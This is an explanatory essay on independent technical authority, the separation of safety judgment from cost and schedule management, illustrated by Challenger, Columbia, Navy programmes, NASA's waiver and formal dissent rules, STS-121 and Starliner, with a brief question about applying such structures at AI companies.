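# Independent technical authority: reporting lines that separate safety judgment from commercial management

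## Why safety judgment is separated from commercial management

Under independent technical authority, engineers or safety specialists judge whether equipment or an operation meets its safety requirements, and they answer for that judgment to someone other than the managers responsible for cost, schedule or revenue. Some organisations that run dangerous technology use this arrangement. NASA has a formal version, and nuclear power and oil companies have their own versions. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face the question of whether to adopt something similar.

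Much of the reasoning for this separation goes back to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, where rubber O-rings should have sealed the gap between segments. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony from nearly everyone involved, and its 1986 report traces the argument over whether to launch almost minute by minute.

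### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The call linked Thiokol's plant in Utah, the launch site at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, the NASA centre that managed the boosters. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold O-rings would stiffen and seal too slowly. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared using a stiff O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight, in January 1985, had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past the main seal and blackened the grease behind it. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, ended the presentation by recommending against a launch below 53°F.

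The data behind the recommendation not to launch were thin. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and had been trying since October to get measurements of how well cold O-rings spring back. Someone on the call pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, argued that the charts did not change the existing case for flying. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, at first stood by the engineers, then asked for a five-minute break from the call.

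The break lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive in the room, said that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the sketches and photographs again and stopped when they saw that they were not getting through. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision, and Kilminster came back on the line to recommend launch. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching before or after the break.

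Lund explained the change in his testimony. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, noticed that no such proof could have existed, because five of the joints held the next morning despite the cold.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Lund and Mason instead described a calm discussion of the facts that ended in a judgment call. Mason said that Hardy's remark had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Motives are hard to establish from testimony given after seven deaths, but the arrangement was flawed whatever the motives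 were. Lund judged the safety margin as an engineer and then, half an hour later, judged it again as an executive of a company with a customer to keep. Even Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and decide otherwise, but nobody in the room had the sole job of judging the margin.

The same combination existed at NASA, where Mulloy was responsible for delivering the boosters and could also excuse their faults. After severe O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, he imposed a launch constraint on the flights that followed, meaning that the safety problem was serious enough to justify not launching. He then lifted the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger. The officials who ran the final launch reviews did not know that he had imposed or lifted it.

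### The vocabulary of the arrangement

*Line management*, which NASA calls programmatic authority, is the chain of managers who answer for output, cost, schedule or revenue. A *reporting line* determines who directs, appraises, pays and can remove someone. Many specialists have both a *solid line* to the person with real power over them and a *dotted line* that carries advice or information but little power. It matters a great deal whether the solid or the dotted line runs to the project.

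A *technical authority* is a person or office outside line management that owns technical requirements and decides on exceptions to them. NASA's *Technical Authority* (2007), a set of training slides, reserves the title for people whose formal delegation traces back to the agency's Administrator and whose funding does not come from the project. An engineer who is on loan to a project and paid from its budget may have influence because they know the hardware better than anyone else, but they cannot hold the authority.

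Each exception takes the form of a *waiver*, which NASA's *Waiver Process* defines as "A written authorization allowing relief from a requirement". *Stop authority* is the power to halt work or a launch until someone has settled a safety concern. For example, NASA's safety chief could suspend any operation in an extreme case, according to the 2007 slides.

When someone outside line management decides on waivers from a requirement, work waits until the manager who wants to proceed has made a case. If an organisation has only a stop authority, work goes ahead until an objector has made one. The engineers on the Challenger call were in the weaker position of objectors, because NASA's launch rules set no temperature limit for the booster joints and so, as Mulloy testified, nobody needed a waiver. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, one that might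 keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, argued that the rocket motor had been qualified only for temperatures down to 40°F (4°C). Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F and therefore within it. McDonald called that reading asinine, since so large a mass of propellant would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold. Regardless of who was right, Mulloy was interpreting the specification while also being responsible for delivery. Authority over a requirement includes deciding what it means, because an engineer's power to veto exceptions has little effect if someone else can decide that no exception is involved.

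An *oversight group* consists of staff inside a company who check the work of its operating units and report above them. Such a group may own no requirements and have no power to stop anything, in which case its influence depends on what it sees and who listens to its reports.

### The separate parts of independence

NASA had safety staff in 1986, but after many hours of hearings, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was surprised that no witness had mentioned them. Nobody had thought to invite any of them to the teleconference held the night before the launch. People often attribute this to a lack of independence, which is fair, but independence covers several things that an organisation can grant or withhold separately.

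One reason for the separation is that supervisors can decide what safety specialists examine. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to supervisors responsible for getting the shuttle ready. At Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the hardware that the office was supposed to check.

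NASA's chief engineer worked at headquarters, away from those pressures, and had overall responsibility for safety across the agency. He had a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of the working week on shuttle reliability and quality, and another a tenth. A safety office can be independent on the organisation chart and still lack the money and staff to check much.

The power to appraise and remove people also matters, though it is easy to overlook because it is not visible in day-to-day work. Under NASA's 2007 rules, a project's chief engineer could hold technical authority and also serve as the project's systems engineering manager, but only if the project manager agreed to the appointment. The chief engineer's authority came from the Administrator, but the chief engineer owed the job in part to the manager whom that authority was supposed to check. NASA added safeguards for these dual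 roles, such as barring the people who held them from approving certain waivers alone, which suggests that it saw the problem.

Safety information can fail to reach the people who need it even where the formal positions are sound. Marshall issued monthly lists of open problems throughout 1984 and 1985, but the commission found that none went to the shuttle programme's managers at Johnson Space Center or to the safety directorate there. A rule change in 1983 had removed most of the duty to report such problems upwards. Johnson's own director of safety had submitted the change, which he later described as an attempt to streamline the system.

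Finally, someone has to hear an appeal, and a dotted-line reporting relationship does not ensure that anyone will. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, testified that he had personally decided not to take the O-ring argument higher. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at about seven in the evening that Thiokol had raised a concern, and heard at about five the next morning that the matter was closed. He did not tell the two officials above Reinartz in the launch chain, and told the commission, "That is not the reporting channel." Those two officials, as well as the launch director and the head of Kennedy, said they had not known of Thiokol's objections. McDonald had kept arguing for delay after the call ended, but the others present told him it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on in an advisory capacity.

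Real designs mix these parts of independence. NASA (2024) described the organisational separation of its programme managers from its engineering, safety and other institutional offices as the cornerstone of how it governs projects. In a May 2026 reorganisation, NASA's associate administrator, to whom its centre directors report, also became its chief engineer. This gave the engineering chain a very senior head who is also accountable for other duties. Whether the change makes the chain more or less independent depends on which part of independence one considers.

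### The three lines model and two objections

Outside engineering, the best-known scheme for dividing these roles is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which issued a revised statement of it in July 2026. Operating managers own the risks their work creates. Specialists in areas such as risk and compliance advise those managers, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of both groups and reports to the board of directors. The revision kept this core structure, according to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. In the position paper it replaced, the IIA said the board must hire and fire the head of audit, approve and resource the audit plan, and meet the auditor without management present. The IIA also conceded there that the specialists are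 "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice is part of how management decides. A technical authority fits this model awkwardly because it works among the specialists, close to the decision, but its rulings on its own requirements bind the managers, a power the model does not give specialists.

The three lines of defense model is popular, but its effect on risk is largely unknown. Schuett (2022) proposes the model for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. He cites a 2015 survey in which 75 per cent of internal auditors said their organisations followed it, but he could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The model has also drawn two objections that apply to any attempt to separate safety judgment from line management.

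The more practical of them is that separation cuts specialists off from the work. Schuett cites earlier critics of the model who complained that specialists often lack the skill to challenge operating staff, and may not realise that they see only what those staff choose to show them. Challenger is a good example. After the Apollo fire of 1967, Congress had established the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a committee of senior advisers, most of them from outside NASA. The panel had reviewed the shuttle since 1971, looking into tyres, brakes and booster nozzles, but the commission found no sign that it ever examined the booster joint. The people who understood the joint best worked at Thiokol, under the managers who overruled them.

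The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) says that independence "does not mean complete isolation", but that leaves open how to be close to the work while staying free of its managers. Closeness alone was not enough for Marshall's reliability office. It sat next to the booster engineers and had the O-ring data, but nobody had assembled it. The field joints had one damaged O-ring over the first nine shuttle flights, then erosion or leakage on more than half of the flights after that. Wiley Bunn, the office's director, said afterwards that the data, properly assembled, "just jumps off the page". The office was also losing staff at the time, so it is unclear whether it failed because it was too near the engineers or because it was too small.

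The other objection is that if a separate office judges safety, the people running the operation may come to see safety as that office's job. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, who put it bluntly: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Something similar happened in 1986 without any separate authority. Hardy would not launch over Thiokol's objection, Thiokol's managers reconsidered that objection because Marshall challenged it, and Lucas took the agreement between the two as a sign that no issue remained. A separate authority might have stopped the launch, or it might have given everyone one more person to rely on.

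NASA said in its 2007 slides that the project manager remains "ultimately responsible" for the safe conduct of the project, and the IIA says much the same of operating managers. This makes managers accountable if something goes wrong, but they may still look for hazards less carefully beforehand when there is a separate safety office.

Several organisations have since tested both objections in practice. NASA created its technical authority after losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation there but found little left of one. Nuclear power companies keep oversight groups alongside their operating staff, and BP built a central safety function after its 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. These organisations' experience is the best available evidence on whether specialists outside the line can stay close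 enough to the work to be useful, and on how they affect the managers inside it.

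## Control of technical requirements and waivers at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew. During launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken the leading edge of the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The managers responsible for keeping the shuttle flying also decided which technical requirements to waive.

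### Foam strikes and the shuttle's safety staff

By Columbia's last flight, foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. Two flights earlier, a piece had come off the same part of the tank that later shed the foam that hit Columbia, and it had struck a booster. At the readiness review for the next launch, managers justified flying by restating earlier assessments of foam loss, and nobody pressed them on why this piece had come off. Nobody mentioned the strike at the review for Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the Mission Management Team, which oversaw the flight from the ground, looked up the reasoning behind the earlier decision to fly and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

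The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers, had to estimate the damage. They asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit, but shuttle managers refused because they thought pictures unnecessary. The engineers then had to prove that the crew was in danger without the images that might have proved it, much as Lund had been asked to prove that Challenger was not ready to launch. They relied on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was meant for. Three months earlier, the shuttle programme had predicted that moving some of Boeing's engineering work, including Crater analysis, from California to Houston would raise the risk to missions because few experienced engineers were willing to move. Both the assessment team and the management team included safety staff, who said little.

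The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed the safety staff's silence to a lack of money and analytical capacity of their own. After Challenger, the presidential commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority, independent of the programmes. NASA opened a headquarters office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority, and safety offices at the field centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended central funding, but NASA did not adopt it. By 2003 the shuttle programme was buying safety services from the centres, so its budget determined how much checking it received. At Johnson Space Center, the head of the shuttle safety division organised the pre-launch safety review for headquarters while also advising the shuttle programme manager on safety.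 The Board pointed out that he was assessing his own activities.

Waivers had accumulated under the same arrangement. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would mean losing the shuttle and its crew. Waivers covered 3,233 of these, about three-quarters, because NASA could not redesign or replace the parts. More than 36 per cent of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. Some of this was unavoidable in a vehicle designed in the 1970s, and the Board acknowledged that the programme attacked most hazards aggressively. But the shuttle programme held all authority over schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers, so nobody outside it was responsible for checking whether old waivers were still justified.

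### The Navy's separate consents

The Board looked to the US Navy for a better model. The Navy started SUBSAFE, its Submarine Flooding Prevention and Recovery programme, two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. SUBSAFE certifies that a submarine's hull and the systems exposed to sea pressure will keep water out, and that the crew can recover if flooding starts. The Navy restricted a submarine's depth and manoeuvres until it was recertified, which gave everyone who wanted the boat in full service a reason to finish the work.

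A SUBSAFE requirement can be relaxed only if the programme manager, who has to consider cost and schedule, asks for the change. The organisation with final authority over technical requirements and the separate organisation that verifies compliance must both approve it. The Board thought that NASA had written its requirements just as clearly but waived them much more easily.

Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Department of Energy organisation responsible for the reactors on warships, goes further in making safety part of engineering. The fleet operates the reactors day to day, within limits that an independent division of Naval Reactors sets. The engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety themselves, instead of leaving it to a separate office that checks their work. The director serves for at least eight years, longer than most of the projects whose managers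 might press for an exception. Staff record the reasoning behind every technical requirement, so anyone who later wants to relax one can find out what it was for.

The Navy has logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that independently verifies the Air Force's rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 per cent of the time, against 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. These records do not isolate the effect of independent authority. The Board chose organisations with good records and did not look for similar structures that had failed. The Navy programmes also had thorough training and relative immunity from budget pressure, and military and commercial launches differ in more than who verifies them. The comparison is good evidence that separate control of requirements is workable, but weaker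 evidence that it was the main reason for the results.

### Recommendation R7.5-1

The Board's recommendation R7.5-1 called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority for the shuttle. It would develop and maintain the technical standards for every shuttle project, and only it could grant waivers from them. The programme would have had to take every new waiver request to engineers with no stake in the launch date.

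The authority would also own the hazard reporting system and the failure mode and effects analysis, which works out how each part can fail and what would follow. It would study trends and risks in sub-systems, whole systems and the enterprise, and carry out integrated hazard analysis, which looks for dangers that arise when parts interact. Foam was one such danger, since it came off the tank and hit the orbiter, and different offices managed the two. Sometimes the orbiter office took charge of the problem, sometimes the tank office did, and sometimes nobody recorded it as an anomaly. Since 2001 the programme had required Boeing to analyse hazards only within each sub-system.

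The authority would decide which events were anomalies, and this would give it a good deal of control over what is investigated. The shuttle's problem database, for example, included only the foam strikes that someone had declared in-flight anomalies, which hid the full extent of the trend.

Before each flight, the authority would independently verify launch readiness. It would also approve the terms of a recertification programme for the ageing shuttle. NASA was to complete this check, from the shuttle's materials upwards, before flying it beyond 2010. (The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* lists recertification as R9.2-1, but R7.5-1 cites it as R9.1-1.) NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

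Under a companion recommendation, the headquarters safety office would have its own resources and direct command of the shuttle's safety organisation. NASA had to produce only a detailed plan for these changes before flying again, and then report its progress to Congress each year.

### From one central authority to three

NASA's first version, between 2004 and 2006, resembled the Board's design. The chief engineer at headquarters held a single Independent Technical Authority and issued warrants to senior engineers, each of whom made the technical decisions for a particular system or discipline. In 2006 the agency changed how it managed programmes and projects and wrote the changes into a new edition of its project rules (NASA, 2010). It replaced the single authority with three, one for engineering, one for safety and mission assurance, and one for health and medical matters.

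Each technical authority begins with NASA's Administrator, who delegates engineering and safety authority to the associate administrator, the agency's most senior civil servant. The associate administrator delegates engineering authority to the chief engineer and safety authority to the chief of safety and mission assurance. They delegate it to the directors of the field centres, such as Johnson and Marshall, who delegate it to named individuals on each project. The Administrator delegates health and medical authority to the chief health and medical officer. Centre managers sign the performance appraisals of the technical authorities at their centre, but project managers still have a say in who holds engineering authority over their projects.

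NASA routes technical authority through its centres, which keeps it close to the work. It expects technical authorities to take part in a project's daily activities so that they can give their views in time to matter. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that independent specialists lose touch. However, the centre director, who holds the authority, also runs the institution whose engineers build the hardware, and so has some interest in the project going well, though a weaker one than the project manager's.

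The May 2026 reorganisation made the associate administrator chief engineer as well, so one person now holds two links in this delegation. *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) also has the mission directorates, the headquarters divisions that run NASA's programmes, report directly to the Administrator. This separates engineering further from the programmes, since their reporting lines now meet only at the Administrator. However, merging the two posts removes a separate reviewer between the chief engineer and the Administrator. Under the 2024 rules, the associate administrator also approves each programme's commitment agreement, which sets its high-level requirements. If the associate administrator still has that duty, the chief engineer now also approves what programmes must deliver. NASA has kept a separate chief of safety and mission assurance, and in autumn 2026 it named the astronaut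 Christina Koch acting deputy chief engineer.

### What NASA kept and what it dropped

Set against R7.5-1, the present arrangement keeps the principle of independent engineers deciding on technical requirements, but spreads or omits several of the duties.

| R7.5-1 | Present arrangement |
|---|---|
| Develop and maintain technical standards | Kept, divided among three authorities |
| Be the only body that can waive them | Changed: the organisation that set a requirement decides, unless it has formally delegated the power |
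| Analyse trends and risks | Partly kept: the chief engineer directs a centre that makes independent technical assessments, and the safety chief audits programmes |
| Own failure analysis and hazard reporting | Not among the listed duties of a project's technical authorities |
| Conduct integrated hazard analysis | Not among those duties |
| Decide what is an anomaly | Not among those duties |
| Independently verify launch readiness | Shared: the heads of the three authorities jointly chair a safety and mission success review |
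| Approve recertification terms | Lapsed with the shuttle, which last flew in 2011 |
| Take funding directly from headquarters | Loosened: funding must come from outside the programme |
| Have no connection to cost or schedule | Loosened: technical authorities help projects balance safety and technical merit against cost and schedule |

Losing the power to declare anomalies seems the most serious of these omissions, because a waiver system deals only with problems that someone has already recognised. The issue came up again after Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a troubled test flight in 2024. NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026. That month, NASA also published the latest annual report of its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which recommended that the agency require timely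 declaration of mishaps and high-visibility close calls.

The loosened rule on cost and schedule is harder to judge. An engineer who understands a project's budget may propose a fix the project can afford, and a manager is more likely to listen. But the Board wanted at least one person in the discussion who did not have to care about the budget. A technical authority who has spent months helping a project balance safety against schedule may find it awkward to refuse that project a waiver.

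### One waiver request from engineer to signature

NASA (2020) set the principles for waivers in a governance handbook. NASA revised the handbook in 2023 and still listed it in 2026, after its expiry date of June 2025. The detailed procedure is in the interim directive of December 2024, which NASA extended to 31 January 2026 while it prepared a new edition of its project rules.

Suppose an engineer on a spacecraft project finds that a valve cannot meet the test margin in one of NASA's engineering standards. The engineer holds no technical authority but must raise the problem with the project manager, engineering managers at the centre, or the project's chief engineer, who does hold technical authority. A lead discipline engineer, a senior specialist from the centre, helps look for a design that would comply.

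If they find none, the next step is to establish who owns the requirement. Programme managers own those that describe what the mission must deliver, and the chief engineer cannot excuse a project from them unless they are technical. The engineering side owns the standard for the valve. Someone may also argue that the standard does not apply to this kind of valve, which is a decision for whoever holds delegated oversight for the organisation that wrote it. That could be the project's chief engineer. In the argument about the booster's 40°F limit on the eve of the Challenger launch, Mulloy, the manager responsible for delivery, interpreted the specification himself.

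A project that wants relief from a technical requirement submits a written request with its reasons, an evaluation of the risk and references to all the supporting material. NASA calls this relief a deviation if the project asks for it before the requirement comes under formal change control, and a waiver if it asks afterwards. The project must also notify the next level of management of the request.

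The organisation that established a standard decides whether to waive its requirements. Headquarters decides for agency-wide standards unless it has formally delegated that power, for instance to a NASA centre. No organisation may delegate authority over an engineering requirement to the programme's managers. Whoever decides must consult the other organisations that helped to set the requirement and obtain the agreement of any with a substantial interest in it. Management one level up can overrule the decision.

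The waiver process is shorter for technical requirements that the project has derived from higher-level ones. The project's chief engineer may approve the waiver request, but only after an independent expert responsible for that technology has agreed. Without this second opinion, the chief engineer, who leads the project's engineering, could excuse the team's own design from a requirement. Safety and medical requirements have their own versions of the process. Approved requests become part of the project's permanent records.

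The procedure shares two of SUBSAFE's strengths, since the manager who wants an exception cannot grant it and other interested parties must agree. But the Navy keeps exceptions to a minimum, whereas NASA calls tailoring, its general term for adjusting requirements to a project, "both an expected and accepted part" of setting them. NASA wants project teams to trim requirements to the minimum needed for safety and success, and hopes to increase what it calls "decision velocity". This makes sense for an agency that flies cheap experimental probes as well as astronauts, because rules written for a crewed capsule would make many small missions impractical. It also makes the quality of the system depend heavily on the people who review the requests. Each of the shuttle's waivers also came with a written rationale, and a 1988 review found those rationales biased towards proving the design safe.

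NASA's rules also bind contractors only as far as their contracts specify. For the Crew Dragon and Starliner capsules, NASA bought a transport service at a fixed price from SpaceX and Boeing. *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's view that using such contracts for spacecraft still in development blurred the division of responsibility and reduced NASA's ability to maintain enough technical oversight. A company needs no waiver from a requirement that NASA left out of the contract, so whoever negotiates the contract gains some of the power over requirements. The panel called for technical authority with assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, standards applied consistently across programmes, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders.

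### Who accepts the remaining risk

A signed waiver leaves some risk in place, and NASA requires several people to agree to it. The relevant technical authorities must concur on the technical merits. If the risk is to people or expensive hardware, the responsible safety organisation must agree that it is acceptable. If human safety is at stake, the people who will face the danger (the astronauts, on a crewed flight) or their official representatives must formally consent, and so must their supervisors. The programme, project or operations manager then formally accepts the risk.

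That last signature is consistent with the rule, unchanged since 2007, that the manager remains responsible for the project's safety as well as its technical, cost and schedule commitments. The Board had criticised NASA for making programme managers balance cost, schedule and safety. They still do, but they can no longer accept a risk without the technical authorities' concurrence.

The requirement to concur is not quite a veto, because a manager may proceed at risk while superiors consider a dispute with the technical authority. The manager must judge this to be in the project's best interest, and the next level of both the management and technical chains must be told first.

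## What happens when the safety authority disagrees with management

At NASA, a technical authority who does not concur with a project manager's decision can take the dispute to higher management by raising a *formal dissent*, as can any other team member. NASA's governance handbook, *NPD 1000.0C* (2023), defines this as a substantive disagreement with a decision or action that someone considers contrary to the agency's interests, and important enough for higher managers to review promptly.

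### How a formal dissent works

NASA gives people who doubt a decision three choices: agree with it, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. An early guide to the procedure, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's*, lists remarks that do not amount to a dissent, such as "I disagree but I can live with it." Dissenters of any rank decide for themselves whether an issue is serious enough, but they must know the subject and give clear reasons.

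NASA would prefer to settle most disagreements before they reach formal dissent. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, explain how this should work at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. A technical authority looks for people who think a decision is wrong, helps the project manager understand their reasoning and tries to resolve the matter within the project. If that fails, the dissenter asks for the formal procedure, and the technical authority guides them through it. Hyde and colleagues call it "churn" when a dispute drags on, most often because people keep fighting a decision without filing a dissent that would force a resolution.

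Once someone has raised a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint memo setting out the facts they agree on, each position with its reasons and likely consequences, and their recommendations. A representative of each side must approve the text. According to NASA's early guide, other programmes had found that writing an issue down made it less personal and sometimes settled it. If time is short, the two sides can present the same material orally, with every affected organisation present, and write it up afterwards.

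The memo about the dispute goes to the next level of management, and the level above that must also hear of it. Notifying a second level would have mattered in 1986, when Stanley Reinartz, one level above the shuttle's booster project, kept the O-ring argument from the officials above him.

Under *NID 7120.148*, the interim directive that contains NASA's project rules, a project manager and a technical authority who disagree raise the dispute through both of their reporting lines at once. The two people at each level try to resolve it together. The dispute can go from the project to the programme, then to the head of the mission directorate and the chief engineer or head of safety, and finally to the Administrator. Managers at each level record their decision and give it to the dissenter, who may appeal. A manager who overrules someone must explain why to that person and to those above them.

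NASA promises dissenters "no suppression or retribution", but the dissent rules in the handbook and the directive set no penalty for retaliation and assign nobody to investigate it. A dissenter who faces retaliation has to rely on other protections, such as federal whistleblower law.

It is hard to know how often such procedures change a decision. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, looked at dissent channels across the US government, and its *Stifling Dissent* notes few public cases in which using one led to a change or to serious reconsideration. Some channels only make leaders aware of a dissent, while others require someone to investigate and reach a conclusion. Channels that require an investigation exist mostly where the disputes are technical, as at NASA.

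### Why NASA dropped the word "opinion"

Until 2020, NASA called a formal dissent a "dissenting opinion". Stephen Jurczyk, then NASA's associate administrator, explained in a memo that the old term implied a dissent could rest on something other than data (NASA, 2020). NASA expected data from anyone who challenged a project decision.

Requiring data makes sense as a defence against vague objections, but the engineers who worried about Challenger and Columbia did not have the data to prove their case. The standard in NASA's handbook is "a clear and sound rationale", which leaves room to argue that missing data is itself a reason to wait. A manager who took the memo literally might not accept that argument.

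The same reform nearly changed the procedure much more. In 2017 NASA began reviewing whether its technical authorities still met the intent of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that senior managers kept the structure and its independent funding but wanted a more streamlined path for dissents. The team that worked on this proposed letting each field centre settle dissents itself. NASA's leaders refused, because anyone was supposed to be able to take a dissent as far as the Administrator.

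They agreed instead that a centre director could send an urgent dissent straight to the head of a mission directorate or to the associate administrator. Jurczyk also told every centre to keep a list of its formal dissents, with the status of each and the level it had reached. The associate administrator now also serves as chief engineer, so an urgent engineering dissent sent this way may go to the head of one of the two chains in dispute.

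### The launch of STS-121

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery on STS-121, the second flight after the loss of Columbia. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to go ahead with the launch.

The dispute was about ice-frost ramps, which are lumps of foam over the brackets that hold pressure lines to the external tank. On the previous flight, a one-pound (450 g) piece of foam had come off a wind deflector elsewhere on the tank, and NASA had since removed the deflectors. It wanted to replace the ramps too, but the new design did worse than the old one in a wind tunnel. The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed 0.09 pounds (40 g). Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds (90 g) could break away, and that one of these could be catastrophic if it came off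 at the worst time and place.

NASA's engineers rated the risk "probable/catastrophic", meaning that ramp foam would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights. Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, reported that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally in this category of unacceptable risk. Wayne Hale, the programme manager, agreed with the rating and recommended flying, but said the rating meant he could not accept the risk alone.

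Most of the people at the two-day flight readiness review at Kennedy Space Center voted to launch. O'Connor and Scolese objected, and so did propulsion systems engineers from three NASA centres. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) describes the engineers' position paper, in which they called the risk unacceptable.

Scolese wanted to fix the ramps before flying. O'Connor thought the risk was "just barely" unacceptable, and voted no partly to make sure the decision went to the highest level. Both men thought the danger was to the shuttle, not its crew. If foam damaged the heat shield, the astronauts could shelter in the International Space Station until another spacecraft fetched them.

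Griffin agreed about the crew but disputed the rating. Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections* (2006) printed his explanation in full. He said shuttles had flown with these ramps more than 110 times, and the ramps had not caused either of the two shuttle losses. Because the models predicted more trouble than the flights had shown, he thought NASA did not understand the foam well and had to fly to learn more.

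Griffin was also thinking about the schedule. The shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and a delay would push the flights needed to finish the space station into the last year or two. He said that worrying about "schedule risk four years in the future" was his job, not that of the chief engineer or the safety office.

Griffin's argument from the flight record was weaker than it sounds. Even after 113 flights without a loss from the ramps, the risk could still have been as high as 2.6 per cent per flight, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, the chance of losing a shuttle over the 16 flights Griffin expected would be about one in three. NASA had also been reassured by past flights before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. William Gerstenmaier, the head of space flight, admitted that nobody could explain why larger pieces had not come off.

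The plan to shelter the crew was a better argument, but the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps, and O'Connor conceded that launching it would be a difficult decision.

Normally, a dissent at a flight readiness review would lead to a second review at agency level. O'Connor and Scolese did not ask for one because Griffin, who would have heard the appeal, had already accepted the risk at the first review. Both men signed the certificate of flight readiness with a handwritten note that they were no-go but did not object to the flight, since the risk did not threaten the crew. O'Connor told reporters that he was not going to "lie down in the flame trench" to stop the launch.

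Discovery flew in July and landed safely. This does not show who was right, because an accident that is probable over 100 flights is still unlikely on any one of them.

The objection did change who made the decision. Hale passed the risk up to Griffin, who heard the case against flying directly from the objectors and then had to defend himself in public. Nothing like this happened before Challenger. But Griffin's presence at the review also meant that the objectors got one hearing instead of two. And since they had written both "no-go" and "no objection", he could easily say that they accepted the flight.

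### The Starliner crewed flight test

Starliner's test flight in June 2024, with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, was meant to last 8 to 14 days. Five thrusters failed on the approach to the space station, and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA and Boeing then argued over whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule.

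In February 2025 NASA set up an independent team to investigate, and a year later NASA released the team's 312-page report. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the report in detail. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, for the part on organisation.

Before the launch, thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and tests had shown that they might get hotter than their qualification allowed. NASA accepted the risk without resolving these problems, and the investigators concluded that it had in effect mischaracterised the danger. The technical authorities had to concur in accepting the risk, so they either agreed to an understated risk or lost the argument. They were also poorly placed to judge the risk, because NASA had taken what the investigators called a hands-off approach to the contract and had never gathered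 enough data about the spacecraft.

In a letter to NASA staff quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), Jared Isaacman, the current Administrator, wrote that more than 30 scheduled launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". Witnesses told the investigators that managers in the Commercial Crew Program, which ran the contract, were seen as able to succeed only if Starliner launched.

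The arguments grew worse once the crew was in orbit. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Engineers had faced the same reversal before the Challenger accident and during Columbia's last flight. One person compared holding an opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings. The Space Review does not separate the technical authorities from the other engineers and managers in these accounts, so it is not clear how the authorities used their position.

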